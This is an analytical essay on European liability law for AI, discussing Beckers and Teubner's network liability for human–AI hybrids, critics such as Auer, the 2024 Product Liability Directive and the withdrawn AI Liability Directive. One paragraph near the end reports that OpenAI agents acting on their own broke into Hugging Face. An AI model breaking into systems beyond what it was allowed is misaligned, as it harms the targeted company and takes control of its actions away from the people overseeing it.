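Even sympathetic readers can disagree about which category a case belongs in. Beckers and Teubner treat Google's autocomplete, which suggests search terms as a user types, as a digital assistant. García-Micó, in his review of their book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, cites it as an example of interconnected algorithms. His example of a hybrid is a company board on which an algorithm has a vote, although the board's minutes could show how the algorithm voted.

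Generative AI will make the boundary between network liability and vicarious liability matter more often. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner give computer-assisted journalism, other kinds of "hybrid writing", management by computer, and algorithm-driven diagnosis and treatment as examples of human–algorithm associations. They consider repeated exchanges with ChatGPT an especially hard case. They also list writing and diagnosis among the tasks that a firm delegates to a program, so which rule applies can depend only on how people work with the program.

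Suppose an agency employee uses a program to write a report for a client, and the report defames a competitor. If the employee enters one instruction and delivers the result, the agency has delegated the work and is solely liable for the program's breach. If the employee and the program revise the text together over thirty rounds until nobody can say where the accusation came from, network liability applies, so the producer pays first and the agency bears only its share. The agency thus pays less because its employee was more involved, which is odd if the aim is to make people answer for decisions they delegate. It would also give the agency a reason to present its use of the program as close collaboration and to keep poor records of it.

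A better test than counting the exchanges would be whether each side's contributions shaped what the other did next, and whether this affected the statement that caused the harm. Two rounds may be enough to obscure where the accusation came from if the program proposes a theory and the employee builds on it, but thirty rounds of spelling corrections would leave its origin clear. Under this test, one paragraph of a report could be a hybrid product and another could be delegated work.

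Such a test would suit Beckers and Teubner's wider view that a program's risk depends on how people use it. Their chapter in *Algorithmic Transformation and Diffusion of Power* (2025), edited by Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Burchard, contrasts the harmless use of ChatGPT to write birthday invitations with its use to mass-produce racist posts. But this contrast concerns how much damage the output can do, which doesn't show whether a hybrid exists. A single instruction might produce thousands of racist posts, while a long exchange might produce one invitation.

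## Critics and rival rules

Marietta Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software Agents with Legal Capacity"), attacked Teubner's project before his book with Beckers appeared. Her essay responds to his articles on legal capacity for single software agents. She mentions the association risk only at the end, where she agrees with Teubner that this area is very uncertain. Still, two of her arguments apply to hybrids. She thinks that it is not unusual for a victim to have no claim, and that the law can hold a group responsible without giving it a new legal status.

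### Should victims bear the loss?

Auer points out that compensation is the exception in private law. People normally bear their own losses unless someone else breached a duty, and she suspects that the great majority of losses go uncompensated for this reason without scandal. This serves a purpose, since firms that had to pay for every accident would become too cautious to do useful business. So an uncompensated loss does not show that somebody ought to have paid, even if a program caused it. For Auer, liability depends on whether the people who wrote and used the program took enough care. She expects this test to become more objective as programs grow more complex, with rules on proof that reflect who controlled the risk.

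Beckers and Teubner call this answer almost cynical. They argue on economic grounds that firms will overuse risky programs if they don't pay for the harm. Suppose a program saves its user €5 per decision, but one decision in 10,000 goes wrong and costs someone else €80,000. The average harm is €8 per decision, so society loses an average of €3 each time. A careful user who never has to pay for the harm will run the program anyway, but will stop or look for a better program if made to pay.

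The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to AI. It applies to any activity that does harm despite reasonable care, and private law leaves much of that harm uncompensated. Beckers and Teubner therefore also appeal to equal treatment of human helpers and programs. Auer denies that the cases are alike, because an employer can threaten to recover damages it has paid from a human helper, and no such threat will influence a program. She is right about the program, but the employer also chooses, instructs and monitors the helper, and liability gives the employer a reason to do this well whether the helper is a person or a machine.

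Equal treatment is a much weaker argument for network liability. The human counterpart of a hybrid is a team of people, and if every member is careful but their combined work harms an outsider, tort law usually gives the outsider no claim. Under network liability, the outsider would have a claim if one member of the team had been a program, so equal treatment counts against the rule. Beckers and Teubner could reply that mixed teams cause harm more often than human ones, or in ways that are harder to guard against, but they offer no figures for this.

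They also warn that people will be less willing to use promising programs if victims bear the risk, and note that this worry is especially common in medicine. That is a reason to compensate patients, but it doesn't settle who should pay, since a public fund would reassure them too.

### Responsibility without a new legal status

Auer also objects to the step from social actor to legal subject. She argues that the law need not give a group legal capacity just because it communicates as a collective. Otherwise, ecosystems and animal communities would qualify too. Her counterexample is product liability. Many people contribute to a modern product, yet the manufacturer is liable whatever its legal form, and this liability does not give it any legal capacity it lacked before.

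Network liability is consistent with much of this, because the people and companies that pay already have legal capacity. The collective actor serves only to spare the court from tracing the wrong to a particular member. The concept of a defect serves the same purpose in product liability. A court can find that a car's brakes were unsafe without learning who in the factory was careless or treating the car as a wrongdoer. A legislature could likewise make the businesses involved jointly liable when people and software together produce a result below a certain standard, without needing a collective actor.

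Judges have less freedom because they have to build on existing legal concepts. If a hybrid can commit a wrong, they can borrow from the rules on partnerships and companies, which is probably the best practical reason for keeping the collective actor. On García-Micó's reading of the 2021 book, network liability requires limited legal capacity for the network, though not for the program. But Auer lists other starting points, such as adding up individual responsibilities or placing the burden of proof on the party in whose sphere the harm arose. She wants lawyers to study them for industrial production, capital markets and employment as well. So she accepts that groups may have to answer for harm, and disputes only that this requires a new legal person.

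### Fault, strict liability and electronic persons

The mildest rival rule keeps fault liability and adds duties. The EU's AI Act imposes more duties on riskier systems, and national courts can consider a breach of those duties when deciding whether someone was at fault. Beckers and Teubner find this elegant at first sight, because it respects national differences and lets lawmakers reclassify systems as technology changes. They rightly object that it still leaves a gap in liability when everyone has met every duty, but the number of such cases depends on how demanding the duties are. For example, a producer required to test how office workers read its program's output might have discovered that "overdue" was ambiguous before a clerk reported the wrong customers to a credit agency. But courts that demand an impossible level of care are in effect applying strict liability.

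Strict liability for operators, which the European Parliament has supported, would be simpler for a hybrid's victims, who would not have to show that the decision was unlawful or that the human and AI contributions were inseparable. Beckers and Teubner object that operators would then pay for lawful decisions too. This objection is strong in journalism, because an accurate report on tax evasion can ruin a company, and the newspaper should not have to compensate it. It is weaker in medicine, because no one benefits from a wrong diagnosis as the public benefits from a true report.

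They also think it unfair to burden only the operator when producers and programmers help to create the risk. An operator could deal with this in its contract with the producer, but a small newspaper may lack the bargaining power.

The most radical rival rule would make the program itself liable. The legal scholar Susanne Beck has proposed a public register of machines, each with its own capital. Manufacturers and users would have to provide this capital before anyone used the machine in public. Victims could then look up whom to sue and how much money was available. Beckers and Teubner answer that this would not help with hybrids, because nobody could tell whether the program or the human had made the mistake. They would accept electronic persons only if programs came to act for their own profit. Even a very capable AI agent fails this test while it works for a customer, because the test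 depends on whose interests the program serves.

Some of Teubner and Beckers's objections to electronic persons also apply to their own long-term plan, in which the hybrid becomes a full legal person. If the hybrid had to hold capital, the money would sit idle, as they say a robot's would. If only the hybrid were liable, its members could use it to escape liability. Keeping the members liable would prevent this, but the victim would then gain little from the new legal person.

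### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

Of the rival rules, product liability has changed the most since Beckers and Teubner wrote. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The new directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

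The text of the new directive gives little support to Beckers and Teubner's view that product liability is mostly fault liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and having been careful is not a defence. The closest defence is that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is limited because it also takes account of what could be discovered while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates. Their view is more plausible for software design, because a court may find it hard to decide what safety people can expect from a program without asking what a careful developer would have done.

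They also see a contradiction in treating a program as an object while judging its decisions by a standard of conduct. This seems less serious, because a court can ask whether a diagnostic program performs well enough without deciding whether it is an actor.

The directive's evidence rules should help some victims of hybrids. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes a defect. When a claimant has excessive difficulty proving a defect, a causal link or both, especially because of technical complexity, the court must also presume them if the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

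Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program reach a wrong diagnosis together and the patient is injured. Under the directive, if a defect in the program helped cause the injury, the doctor's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, so the patient doesn't have to divide the damage between them. For physical injury, the directive does much of what Beckers and Teubner want from network liability.

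The directive does not help if the program was as safe as people could expect and the doctor was careful. But the safety test covers reasonably foreseeable use, so a court might find a defect if careful doctors were likely to misread the output. The directive also does not make most users liable. A hospital is liable as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as when it developed the software for its own use.

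The bigger gap concerns the kind of loss. The European Union limited compensation to natural persons and to three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excluded property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. The effect on typical cases is as follows:

| Case | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| A doctor and a program misdiagnose a patient, who suffers an injury | Yes, if a defect in the program caused it |
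| Reporters and software falsely accuse a man | Only if a defect caused him medically recognised psychological harm |
| Reporters and software falsely accuse a company | None |
| A clerk misreads a program's list, and a customer fails to get a mortgage | None |
| A trading program loses an investor's money | None |

The new directive thus does not cover harm to reputation or purely financial loss, the losses for which network liability would add most. In the robo-advice case (last row), Beckers and Teubner say that product liability would not help the investor because his broker had breached no duty under it. Under the new directive, the decisive reason is that he lost only money. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, says that a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan,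 which leaves customers to bear the losses from its agent.

The directive could also obstruct network liability. Member states may not adopt stricter rules on defective products, although they may keep liability that rests on other grounds. In González Sánchez (2002), a case on the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice gave fault and warranties against hidden defects as examples of such grounds. Network liability makes the producer pay first even if it was not at fault. Beckers and Teubner could argue that this liability rests on the hybrid's unlawful decision, not on a defect in the software. A producer would have good reason to contest this if the directive covers the victim's loss.

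### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second measure for cases that product liability misses. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept national fault rules but given victims better access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission published the formal notice of withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

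The withdrawal matters for a person whom reporters and software have falsely accused, because national fault rules can cover harm to reputation and the proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue. The proposal would not have helped if everyone involved had been careful, so Beckers and Teubner's objection to fault liability applies to it as well.

The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members demanded new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. Parts of the act are not yet in force, and a package on which Kokalari led Parliament's work has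 delayed a core part of it. Victims can't base a claim on a breach of the act's duties until those duties apply.

Neither side was arguing for network liability. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak made an argument for product liability by comparing AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which the manufacturer pays. In the background incident, OpenAI agents acting on their own broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Beckers and Teubner would treat as an autonomy risk. Van Sparrentak wants the new rules to cover testing and development, but the Product Liability Directive may not cover harm at that stage, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

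### Reception

Two reviewers of the book were favourable. García-Micó concludes that its rules strike "a good balance between compensation, innovation, and prevention". He calls the approach sectoral, referring to its three socio-digital institutions, but Beckers and Teubner use that word for the industry-by-industry rules they reject. Ochs also finds the book convincing, despite its inconsistent mix of systems theory and actor-network theory. Neither reviewer tests network liability on a difficult case or asks how a court would measure control and benefit, so their approval is weak evidence that the rule would work.

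Some work that does not respond to the book appears to support it. Beckers and Teubner cite Rónán Condon's *Network Responsibility* (2022) as an advanced account of network liability, and Anat Lior's article *The AI Accident Network* (2021) for applying network liability to digital technology. Lior's support is less clear, because they also list an earlier article of hers among the proposals to apply vicarious liability across the board.

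Beckers and Teubner place Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of tort law, among those who rely on economic analysis, an approach they consider too narrow. They think it explains incentives for care but gives little weight to whether victims receive compensation. Yet their own claim that the liability gap subsidises risky programs is also economic. In the German edition, they thank Wagner and Dimitrios Linardatos, a German scholar of private law, for discussions, but this doesn't mean either accepts network liability.

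Network liability appears to remain an academic proposal. The EU's legislature has not adopted it. The new directive makes manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain liable and does not treat people and software as a joint wrongdoer. Beckers and Teubner wrote in 2024 that existing law so far ruled out attaching liability to the collective action of people and machines. Yet their chapter heading presents network liability as a proposal for the law as it stands. The two statements are consistent only if they mean that judges could develop the rule without a new statute but had not yet done so.
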